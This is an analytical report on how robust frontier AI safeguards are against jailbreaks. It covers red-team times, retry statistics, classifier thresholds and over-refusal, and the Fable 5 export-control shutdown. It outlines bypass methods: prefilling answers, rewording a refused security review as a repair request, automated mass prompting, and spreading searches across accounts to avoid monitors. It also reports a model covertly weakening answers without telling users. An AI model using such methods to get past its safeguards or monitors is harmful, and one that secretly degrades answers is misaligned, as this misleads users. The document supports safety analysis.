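| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | a jailbreak in every round before launch, often within hours |

The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is the most encouraging result in the series. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it as a 40-fold increase in the time needed. AISI credits extra layers of safeguards, including Anthropic's classifiers, and developers' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. It expects a novice would take far longer than its experts did.

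However, the 10 minutes were spent finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the 7 hours were spent inventing a new one. The first model might also have taken hours to break if nobody had published an attack on it. Its developer still deserved the bad score, since anyone could have used that attack. But some of the 40-fold increase may come from blocking known attacks, which is easier than making new ones hard to find.

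The institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check whether the final fix worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

The institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of attack and repair, as the previous section described. OpenAI reports that the jailbreaks did not seem to lower the model's scores on public tests of offensive hacking. The fixes evidently stopped particular jailbreaks without removing the underlying weakness.

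The table's biology and cybersecurity results aren't directly comparable, so they don't show progress in one followed by a decline in the other. Developers have defended biology more heavily than most other subjects, so its figures don't apply to other subjects. The testers' access also varied. For GPT-5.6, they had the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and the inside view of its monitoring mentioned earlier, while an ordinary attacker has to guess why an attempt failed.

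The institute had even more help in an earlier test of OpenAI's biology safeguards. OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. It also switched off certain safeguards and account enforcement so the institute could examine parts of the system separately. This kind of access is good for finding weaknesses, but testers who have it may break the safeguards much faster than a criminal would.

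The testers have also been improving. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks, and that defenders are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. So a safeguard that takes six hours to break in two successive years may have become much stronger in between. Automation makes these times even harder to interpret. An expert might spend an hour starting a search that then runs for a week, and counting only the expert's time would make the safeguard look weaker than it is.

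Astra did better in testing. As the previous section described, four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's account of that testing doesn't include a round by the institute, so the table has no figure for Astra.

The private testers' results are hard to compare even with their own earlier results, because the criteria changed. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI asked them for techniques that produced forbidden answers on several examples, and before launch it fixed the ones they found. For Astra, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help, and OpenAI then assessed how much of its ability the jailbroken model kept. Astra is probably harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6, given its other results, but nobody has published a figure for the hours a jailbreak takes that would show how much harder.

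### Why the number of attempts matters

If a safeguard fails once in every thousand attempts, an attacker has about a 2 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and about a 63 percent chance in 1,000. These figures come from the formula in the first section, which treats attempts as independent. The safeguard will therefore usually stop someone who soon gives up or gets banned, but it is weak against someone who can keep trying.

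Attackers can automate those attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a model that refused to give instructions for making a lethal mixture, then gave them after the institute's red team sent it thousands of automated prompts.

A developer that closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts would force an attacker to use about 50 accounts, on average, before succeeding. That may be little trouble if an account needs only an email address, but it is a serious obstacle if each one needs a verified identity or a payment card. For businesses that serve many people through one account, OpenAI offers an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

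Bans also matter for long tasks. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the effort required rises exponentially. This is true only if the attacker can't retry failures. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each attempt at a step has a 50 percent chance of success. An attacker who can repeat failed steps needs about 200 attempts, which a program can easily make. An attacker who loses everything at the first failure has a 0.5^100 chance of finishing, which is effectively zero. So OpenAI's argument depends heavily on how quickly it acts against accounts, and on whether the attacker can save the work and continue from another account.

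The formula's assumption that attempts are independent is too simple. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined data on repeated attempts at mathematics problems and jailbreaks. For any single problem or request, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially, much as the formula predicts. The average over many requests fell far more slowly, because some requests had a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

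Suppose that one harmful request in ten has a 1 percent chance of success per attempt and the other nine never succeed. The average is still 0.1 percent. After 20 attempts at each request, the attacker has answers to about 1.8 percent of them, close to the 2 percent the simple formula predicts. After 1,000 attempts, the figure is about 10 percent, not the predicted 63 percent. The formula can therefore greatly overstate how many requests an attacker can get answered through repetition alone. It still holds for the request with the 1 percent chance if it uses that figure instead of the average, and that might be the request the attacker cares about.

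Attackers who learn from their failures are a bigger problem for the formula, because their later attempts are better than their early ones. Nasr and colleagues found that one automated attacker did badly at first but improved a lot after a few rounds. Against Data Sentinel, it failed until it found a few prompts that partly worked, which it then quickly refined. An estimate based on its first 20 attempts would have made the defence look far stronger than it was.

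Success rates per attempt can also mislead in a contest. Only 0.3 percent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash when MELON protected it, but contestants still beat the challenge. With PromptGuard, 23.8 percent of submissions against the same model succeeded, compared with 9.3 percent without it. PromptGuard probably didn't weaken the model. The contest rewarded shorter prompts, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting new versions, and the success rate depends partly on how many of them did so.

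OpenAI now reports Astra's results for a given number of attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. This is closer to what an attacker faces than an average over single attempts, but it requires a very accurate grader. If the grading program wrongly marks an answer as harmful once in a thousand times, even a perfect model would fail a test of 1,000 attempts about 63 percent of the time. OpenAI said it expected its GPT-5.6 results to vary more at high numbers of attempts for a related reason, since the grader also has to be right every time.

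### Blocking a family of attacks from one example

Since developers can't foresee every jailbreak, they can try to respond quickly when one appears. The simplest response is to block the exact prompt, but an attacker can get round that by changing a few words. A technique called rapid response aims to block similar prompts too. The developer gives an example of the new jailbreak to a language model, which writes many variations on it for different harmful requests. The developer then trains a classifier on these variations so that it recognises the whole family, and on harmless prompts so that it doesn't block too much.

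Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response*. After seeing one example of each type of jailbreak, their best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15. These are excellent results for so little information, but the attacks came from known types, and no attacker studied the new classifier to find a way round it.

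OpenAI's tests of Astra fit this pattern. Cybersecurity jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer produced successful attacks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Systematic variations on established jailbreaks also failed. Only searches for new techniques succeeded. OpenAI had apparently become good at blocking variants of the jailbreaks it knew, but it still had to discover the others one at a time.

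A developer can't respond to a jailbreak until someone notices it. OpenAI has a team investigating new findings around the clock, which helps with the part of the delay that the company controls. If a jailbreak stays secret for 60 days and the fix then takes one day, attackers have 61 days to use it. Cutting the repair time to an hour would shorten that period by less than 2 percent.

People who post jailbreaks for fun or collect bounties give developers an early warning. A criminal group or a government has strong reason to keep its jailbreaks secret, and one that works well may not trigger the developer's monitors. The developer's best chance of detecting such an attacker may be while they are still searching for a jailbreak. An automated search can produce thousands of blocked prompts, and a monitor that analyses them together might detect the attack before it succeeds. Attackers can reduce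 the risk of detection by spreading the search over many accounts, or by developing the technique on an open-weight model and trying it on the commercial one only at the end.

Rapid response doesn't work for open-weight models once people have downloaded them, because the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

### How long a fix has to last

A fix that attackers eventually beat can still be worth having if it holds long enough. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between developers foreseeing a dangerous ability and criminals being able to use it. During that time, defenders can use the same ability, for example to find and repair flaws in their software.

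A safeguard on a closed model matters less once an open-weight model has the same ability, because attackers can use the open model instead. In 2026 AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cybersecurity abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A safeguard that holds for six months may therefore provide most of the benefit of a permanent one, at least for that ability. The developer then needs a safeguard that holds for its next model, which will have new abilities that open models don't yet have.

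This is more reassuring for computer security than for biology. A company can install a software update in a day, if it knows it needs one. Developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than six months, so a six-month delay would do less to prepare the public for a new virus.

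## What does a stricter safeguard cost, and who pays?

A developer can make a safeguard harder to bypass by having it block anything that looks even slightly suspicious. Attackers then have less room to disguise their requests, but the safeguard also stops more people who mean no harm. These false positives are the main drawback. Safeguards also use staff time and computing power, and they reduce customers' privacy.

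### Choosing a threshold

A classifier scores how harmful each conversation looks, and the developer chooses the threshold score at which to block it. A lower threshold blocks more harmful conversations but also more innocent ones.

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the rest will stop 950 harmful conversations and about 100,000 legitimate ones. It is right about legitimate conversations 99.9 percent of the time, yet fewer than one in a hundred of the conversations it blocks is harmful. The developer could build a better classifier or lower the threshold of the one it has:

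| Invented classifier | Harmful conversations stopped | Legitimate conversations blocked | Legitimate blocks per harmful one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 950 | 100,000 | 105 |
| Better, with a 0.01% false positive rate | 950 | 10,000 | 11 |
| Original with a lower threshold (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1%) | 990 | 1,000,000 | 1,010 |

The better classifier stops just as much harm and blocks about 90,000 fewer legitimate conversations, though it still blocks more than ten legitimate conversations for each harmful one. The lower threshold stops 40 more harmful conversations but blocks 900,000 more legitimate ones, or 22,500 for each additional harmful conversation stopped.

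Whether this is worth it depends on the harm prevented. If each wrong block costs the user a dollar's worth of time, each additional harmful attempt stopped costs users $22,500 in total. That would be a low price for stopping a serious attempt to make a nerve agent, but far too high for stopping an insulting poem. So a developer that tolerates jailbreaks for insults isn't necessarily careless.

More generally, it makes sense to block a request if

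p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the request is harmful, H is the damage that blocking a harmful request would prevent, and C is the cost of blocking a legitimate one. If H is $1 million and C is $1, the developer should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. H is smaller if the attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere, so a model with unique abilities needs a stricter threshold.

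A customer whose request is wrongly blocked can complain or cancel. Missed attacks usually harm people who aren't customers and so can't cancel, which means a developer that listens only to its customers will let too many attacks through.

### The safety margin around Fable 5

Anthropic has its classifiers block some requests that it believes are probably benign, and let through only those that look very clearly safe. It calls these probably benign but blocked requests the "safety margin". The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier may reach the mostly harmless requests in the margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it.

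Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company did this because its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it needed more time to train a classifier that could separate requests for such help from ordinary ones. Waiting for that classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

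The wide margin was therefore partly a way to release the model sooner. Programmers got Fable 5 in June instead of waiting for a solution to a biology problem that didn't concern them. Biologists lost little compared with a delay, which would have left them with no Fable 5 at all, but everyone else could use it while they couldn't.

Anthropic also made each false positive less harmful to users. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one suspected of distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival), the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. A weaker answer is usually better than none, so C is lower, which justifies a wider margin.

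At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. This figure includes sessions in which the classifier triggered correctly, so it is not a false positive rate. It also counts each session once, however many requests the classifier blocked. But if harmful sessions are anywhere near as rare as in the example above, nearly all the affected users were doing something legitimate or at worst borderline.

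OpenAI made a similar choice a month later with GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that the model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. It admits that this can inconvenience benign users, and it lets people in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, retry a prompt on a less capable model.

The tenfold figure can refer to real attacks only if the old safeguards stopped a tenth of them or fewer. If the old safeguards stopped half, the new ones could stop at most twice as many, and most of the extra blocking would fall on activity that only looked harmful. OpenAI's phrase "potentially harmful" could include such activity.

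The available measurements of over-refusal, several of them from earlier sections, count different things:

| System | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic's prototype classifiers, 2025 | Traffic on Claude.ai refused | about 44% |
| Their second version, 2025 | Rise in refusals of real conversations | 0.38 points |
| Anthropic's probe and classifier, 2026 | Real traffic refused | 0.05% |
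| Claude Fable 5 at launch, 2026 | Sessions with any fallback | under 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | SecureBio's harmless biology requests refused | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | SecureBio's harmless biology requests refused | 4.7% |

The first three rows show Anthropic's engineers getting much better at not blocking legitimate users. The company then seems to have given up some of that improvement to make its rules stricter, because its newer models could do more damage. Fable 5's higher figure doesn't mean the technology got worse, since its classifiers cover far more subjects than the earlier ones did. All the figures are Anthropic's own except those from SecureBio's tests.

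### Whose work gets blocked

The average is less than 5 percent, but the blocks fall unevenly. A novelist may never see one, while a security professional whose job is to break into systems with the owner's permission can expect them all day, since Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 block such work for now. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises people doing even routine cybersecurity work to "expect high fallback rates". Those with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply for looser limits, but the programme the page points them to is for the weaker Opus models.

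Stricter safeguards can also lead honest professionals to jailbreak a model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis for business customers, predicts that the first document most security teams share about the model will be a list of prompts that get past its fallbacks. The prediction is plausible, and if it's right, Anthropic's monitoring will be harder because the company will have to tell criminals apart from frustrated defenders using the same tricks.

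Stricter safeguards hinder biologists the most, because legitimate biology research often looks dangerous. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocks questions about isolating toxins would block that project too.

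The lost benefits could be large. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Models of Fable 5's class beat specialised protein models at this without any training for the task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus, which is the reason for withholding the model even from a gene therapy company that would find it valuable.

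In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, and in its own testing this cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 percent. The change mostly helped ordinary users and medical staff, who could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. Most requests about virology, toxicology and drug design still fall back, and Anthropic advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. It has also introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists looser safeguards on other Claude models.

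Ordinary users can trigger the safeguards without asking anything suspicious. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a document can cause a block that the user doesn't understand. Once the app falls back to a weaker model, it stays there until the user switches back, and switching back may cause another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation. Programmers also got more false alarms on routine coding after Anthropic patched the classifier in June.

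### Limits the user couldn't see

A different kind of restriction affected AI researchers. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model deliberately weakened its answers to some requests about building leading AI models without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

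The limits drew strong criticism. One former Anthropic researcher complained that they would hurt people working on AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Within about a day, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible.

Anthropic had a plausible reason for hiding the limits. In a statement that Willison (2026) published on his blog, it said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, with very few false positives. An attacker who can't tell when a safeguard has triggered has trouble learning to avoid it. When Anthropic made the restriction visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

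Still, the 0.03 percent figure leaves out some of the harm a hidden limit does. A researcher who sees a refusal can use another tool, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may base further work on it. And since nobody can tell which answers are affected, everyone in the field has some reason to distrust all of them.

It is also debatable how much this restriction was meant to protect public safety. In its developer guide, Anthropic describes the category as requests that could help develop competing AI models, a use that its commercial terms restrict. Users may reasonably accept being blocked to prevent an epidemic but object when the purpose is to protect the company's lead.

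### What a refusal costs a paying customer

Businesses mostly reach these models through an API, which lets their own programs send requests. In June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for requests it refused before the model wrote anything, or count them against the customer's usage limits. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* now lists three categories in which customers pay for such refusals: biology, the development of leading AI models, and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. Refusals in every category now count against usage limits.

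Anthropic says it charges for refusals in some categories to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose categories with few false positives. Cybersecurity refusals are still free if they come before any output, presumably because more of them are mistakes. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens (word fragments), so a scientist whose 50,000-token paper wrongly triggers the biology classifier pays 50 cents for a refusal.

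The charge probably won't stop a serious attacker. If each of the roughly 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's newest classifier design had been a 1,000-fragment prompt that the system refused at once, the attackers would have paid just under $2,000 in total. That might discourage a hobbyist, but a criminal gang could easily afford it.

Refusals also take up customers' and users' time. An API customer has to set up the fallback to another model, and when the first model declines, the user has to wait through the failed attempt before the second one starts to answer. To avoid repeating the delay, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so the customer may get the weaker model for harmless follow-up questions too.

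Stricter safeguards can also reduce privacy. Anthropic requires that all traffic on its Fable and Mythos models be stored for 30 days so that it can detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Forrester points out that this rule overrode contracts some businesses had negotiated under which Anthropic stored nothing. Anthropic says that it logs all human access to the data and doesn't train models on it. By September it was offering businesses new safeguards that it described as equivalent to storing nothing, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

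All this gives customers reasons to leave, but there is little evidence about how many do. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His business depends on customers who use several models, and users who want to rely less on Claude may still keep using it.

Whether or not many customers left, Anthropic loosened its safeguards in September with Fable 5.1, and some users could expect roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios presented the change as part of an effort to keep customers. Anthropic had said from the start that it would narrow the safeguards as they improved, so commercial pressure may have affected when it loosened them more than whether it did.

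### What the developer pays

The developer also pays for stricter safeguards, though computing is no longer the main cost. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter *Understanding AI*, notes that Anthropic has dramatically cut the cost of its filtering. Computing costs are therefore a weak reason for a rival not to run strong classifiers.

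Testing a stricter safeguard takes more computing. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of processor time to look for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million, which is a lot for a university but not much for a company that trains leading models.

Skilled staff are harder to find. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. Those people stopped doing other work that might have earned more money.

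For the August update to the biology classifier, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier. Fallbacks fell by 85 percent, which suggests that most of the blocking at launch reflected unfinished work and not a fundamental limit. However, the announcement says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, and gives no figure for what it misses, so some of the fall may have come from accepting more risk.

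### Prefilling, a weakness that customers liked

Leaving a known weakness open can be a reasonable trade-off if closing it would do more harm to legitimate users than it would prevent, and if the developer has weighed the two and keeps reviewing the decision. Leaving it open looks more like neglect if the fix is easy and few users would miss what it removes. Prefilling is a useful test case because two leading companies made opposite choices about it.

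Prefilling lets an API customer write the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. A programmer who needs an answer in a strict format can supply the opening bracket, and the model will usually go straight to the data. Anthropic's customer guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, called prefilling a "unique ability" and recommended it for enforcing formats and for keeping the model in character during role play.

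The feature also helps attackers, because refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2024. The example in Anthropic's guide uses a version of Claude from June 2024, so the company was still promoting the feature around the time this weakness became well documented.

OpenAI disabled prefilling in its API. One of its employees has said publicly that the company did this for safety, although it knew customers loved the extra control. An Anthropic employee said one reason Anthropic kept prefilling was that it thought its Constitutional Classifiers were robust to it. Another argument for keeping prefilling was that it added little to the jailbreaks already available, so removing it would annoy customers without stopping many attackers.

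Anthropic withdrew the feature on 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 launched without it, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*. Later models don't support it either, and a request that uses it returns an error. Older models kept it, so customers didn't have to rewrite their programs until they wanted a newer model.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that models had become intelligent enough, and good enough at following instructions, that customers no longer needed prefilling for most purposes. They could ask for a format directly or use a separate feature that guarantees one. Customers therefore lost less by giving up prefilling than they would have with earlier models. Safety may also have played a part, but the company didn't give it as the reason, and the stated reason is enough to explain the decision.

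According to the same guide, customers had also used prefilling to "steer around unnecessary refusals". Legitimate users were relying on a known jailbreak technique because the model refused too often. Anthropic responded that Claude had become much better at refusing only when it should. Reducing false positives can therefore help security directly, by removing a legitimate reason to keep a loophole open.

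Anthropic's choice to keep prefilling until 2026 was easier to defend for some subjects than for others. A classifier that reads the whole answer can catch dangerous chemistry even if the customer wrote the first few words, so Anthropic had a second safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. But Opus 4.6 had no classifier that blocked cyberattacks. If earlier models also lacked one, little else would have stopped a customer who got past the models' trained refusals on that subject. Anthropic could have limited prefilling to vetted customers, or offered only the feature that guarantees a format. Either would have kept much of the benefit for honest customers while taking the tool away from most attackers.

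## What did the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 show?

Developers usually face few consequences when someone jailbreaks one of their models. The main exception came in June 2026, when a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic's newest product was unavailable for nearly three weeks.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that nobody objected.

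On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and wouldn't explain the "national security threat". At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, which restrict the supply of a technology to foreigners. Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government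 had never before used export controls to cut off an AI model that the public was already using.

The order covered every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

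### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's report isn't public, but Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security. She gives the most detailed description of it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers used open-source programs with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

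Moussouris argues that this wasn't a bypass, because defenders need a model to find, fix and test flaws every day. By the formal definition in the first section, it probably was a jailbreak, since a reworded request got much of the help the model had just refused. But she has a good point about the refusal, because if it came only from Anthropic's safety margin, undoing it did little damage.

Anthropic's description is slightly more worrying than hers, because Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how someone could exploit a flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said these demonstrations, called proofs of concept, were the main issue, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

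A test script and a proof of concept can be the same program. A programmer can check a repair by running an attack against the old and new versions to see whether it now fails. A criminal who got hold of that program could run it against anyone who hadn't installed the repair. The repairs are useful to criminals too. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same method to look for flaws.

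Anthropic says the technique gave access only to "routine defensive cybersecurity work". This doesn't fit well with its published rules, which list writing exploits as high-risk dual use that Fable 5 should block. So the safeguards seem to have missed at least one output of a kind they were meant to stop, even if that output was harmless.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed how to reach parts of Mythos that threaten national security. Anthropic responded by testing other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model tested could write the same proof of concept, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and weaker models.

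If these results are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, at least judging by Amazon's examples. Kahn adds that the jailbreak, as Moussouris described it, didn't unlock the ability that made Mythos notable, which was finding several flaws and combining them into a whole attack by itself.

The government's side still has a reasonable argument. Finding known or planted flaws is a fairly easy test, and a weak model may even have memorized some of the known ones during training. The same technique might have let Fable 5 find a flaw in important software that no weaker model could find. Anthropic's tests show that Amazon's examples didn't demonstrate a unique danger, but they don't rule out that the technique could have led to one. Somebody would have had to try it on much harder code to find out.

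Nearly 150 security leaders sided with Anthropic and asked the government to lift the controls, in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They argued that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about what other models could do than about what Amazon found.

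All the main accounts come from people with some stake in the dispute. Anthropic wanted its product back. Moussouris read the report at Anthropic's invitation, and she has opposed broad export controls on security tools for years. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. An unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking said it saw her as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address her technical argument.

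Amazon's motive is harder to work out. As a major investor in Anthropic, it stood to lose money from the shutdown, which makes its warning somewhat more credible. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether that request prompted the tests.

Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, denied any connection between that dispute and the controls. He said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when Amodei refused.

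The government hasn't published the analysis behind its decision. Semafor reported that officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it couldn't establish what evidence they had. Good evidence of this would make the officials' hurry easier to understand. Anthropic says the White House never raised this with the company. Based on the public evidence, the jailbreak looks minor, and shutting down the model for everyone looks like an overreaction.

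### What the patch closed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says that it stops the specific technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it doesn't say that they confirmed the 99 percent figure.

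The fix shows that a developer under enough pressure can close a particular hole in less than three weeks. But the figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic gave no figure for variations on it, or for attackers who had studied the new classifier.

Closing the whole class would be much harder. When a model repairs a flaw, anyone can see where the flaw was by comparing the old code with the new. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a security patch alone. Many ordinary programming jobs require a model to notice flaws, and each one gives an attacker another way to ask for them. A classifier could stop all these requests only by blocking much of normal programming, including the repair of known flaws, which Anthropic's rules explicitly allow. This is why Moussouris says that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed".

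Requests that the patch blocks still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same proof of concept. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the attacker gets roughly the same answer, so the patch may have done little to reduce the danger from the flaws in Amazon's report. It is more useful for harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

The patch made Fable 5 harder for honest programmers to use. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it didn't say how much more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replies that routine coding and debugging are what defenders do all day. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they must put up with Fable 5's interruptions, while attackers can use foreign or open-weight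 models that export controls don't reach.

### A scale for grading jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Amodei told officials that this one was narrow, but they had no agreed test of whether a narrow jailbreak justified a shutdown. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It grades each jailbreak on four axes:

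| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do as much | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

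The sum of the scores determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders can raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick fix for the jailbreak or if combining it with another makes it more dangerous, but they can't lower it.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without being scored on the other factors. The Log4Shell jailbreak from an earlier section is therefore rated CJS-0 now that every scanner detects the flaw, even if the technique is public and works every time.

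If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would also score at or near zero for capability gain. With a score of zero, it would be graded CJS-0 and only noted for the record. With a score of one, the other three axes would also count, and they could raise the grade because the technique was simple and newspapers soon described it. The final grade could therefore depend heavily on a single point, which the developer itself may award.

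Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to judge how much harm it adds. But those tools include other companies' models, so when one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, everyone else's jailbreaks look less severe. If three companies' models all give the same dangerous help when jailbroken, each company can truthfully say that its own jailbreak adds no harm, even though the public would be safer if all three fixed theirs.

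Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the idea but warns that the software industry relied too heavily on such scores. CVSS rates a flaw without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system matters, and the US government has stopped basing its repair deadlines on it. A jailbreak scale could have the same problem, because a technique is far more dangerous against an AI agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot, and none of the four axes directly measures this.

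Resilient Cyber also objects to developers maintaining the scale used to grade their own products. It would prefer that an independent body maintain it, such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI. The writer helped found that project, so this preference isn't surprising, but the concern is fair. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, describes a similar problem for testers in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. He says developers listen to his organisation's findings but dispute how severe they are, and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

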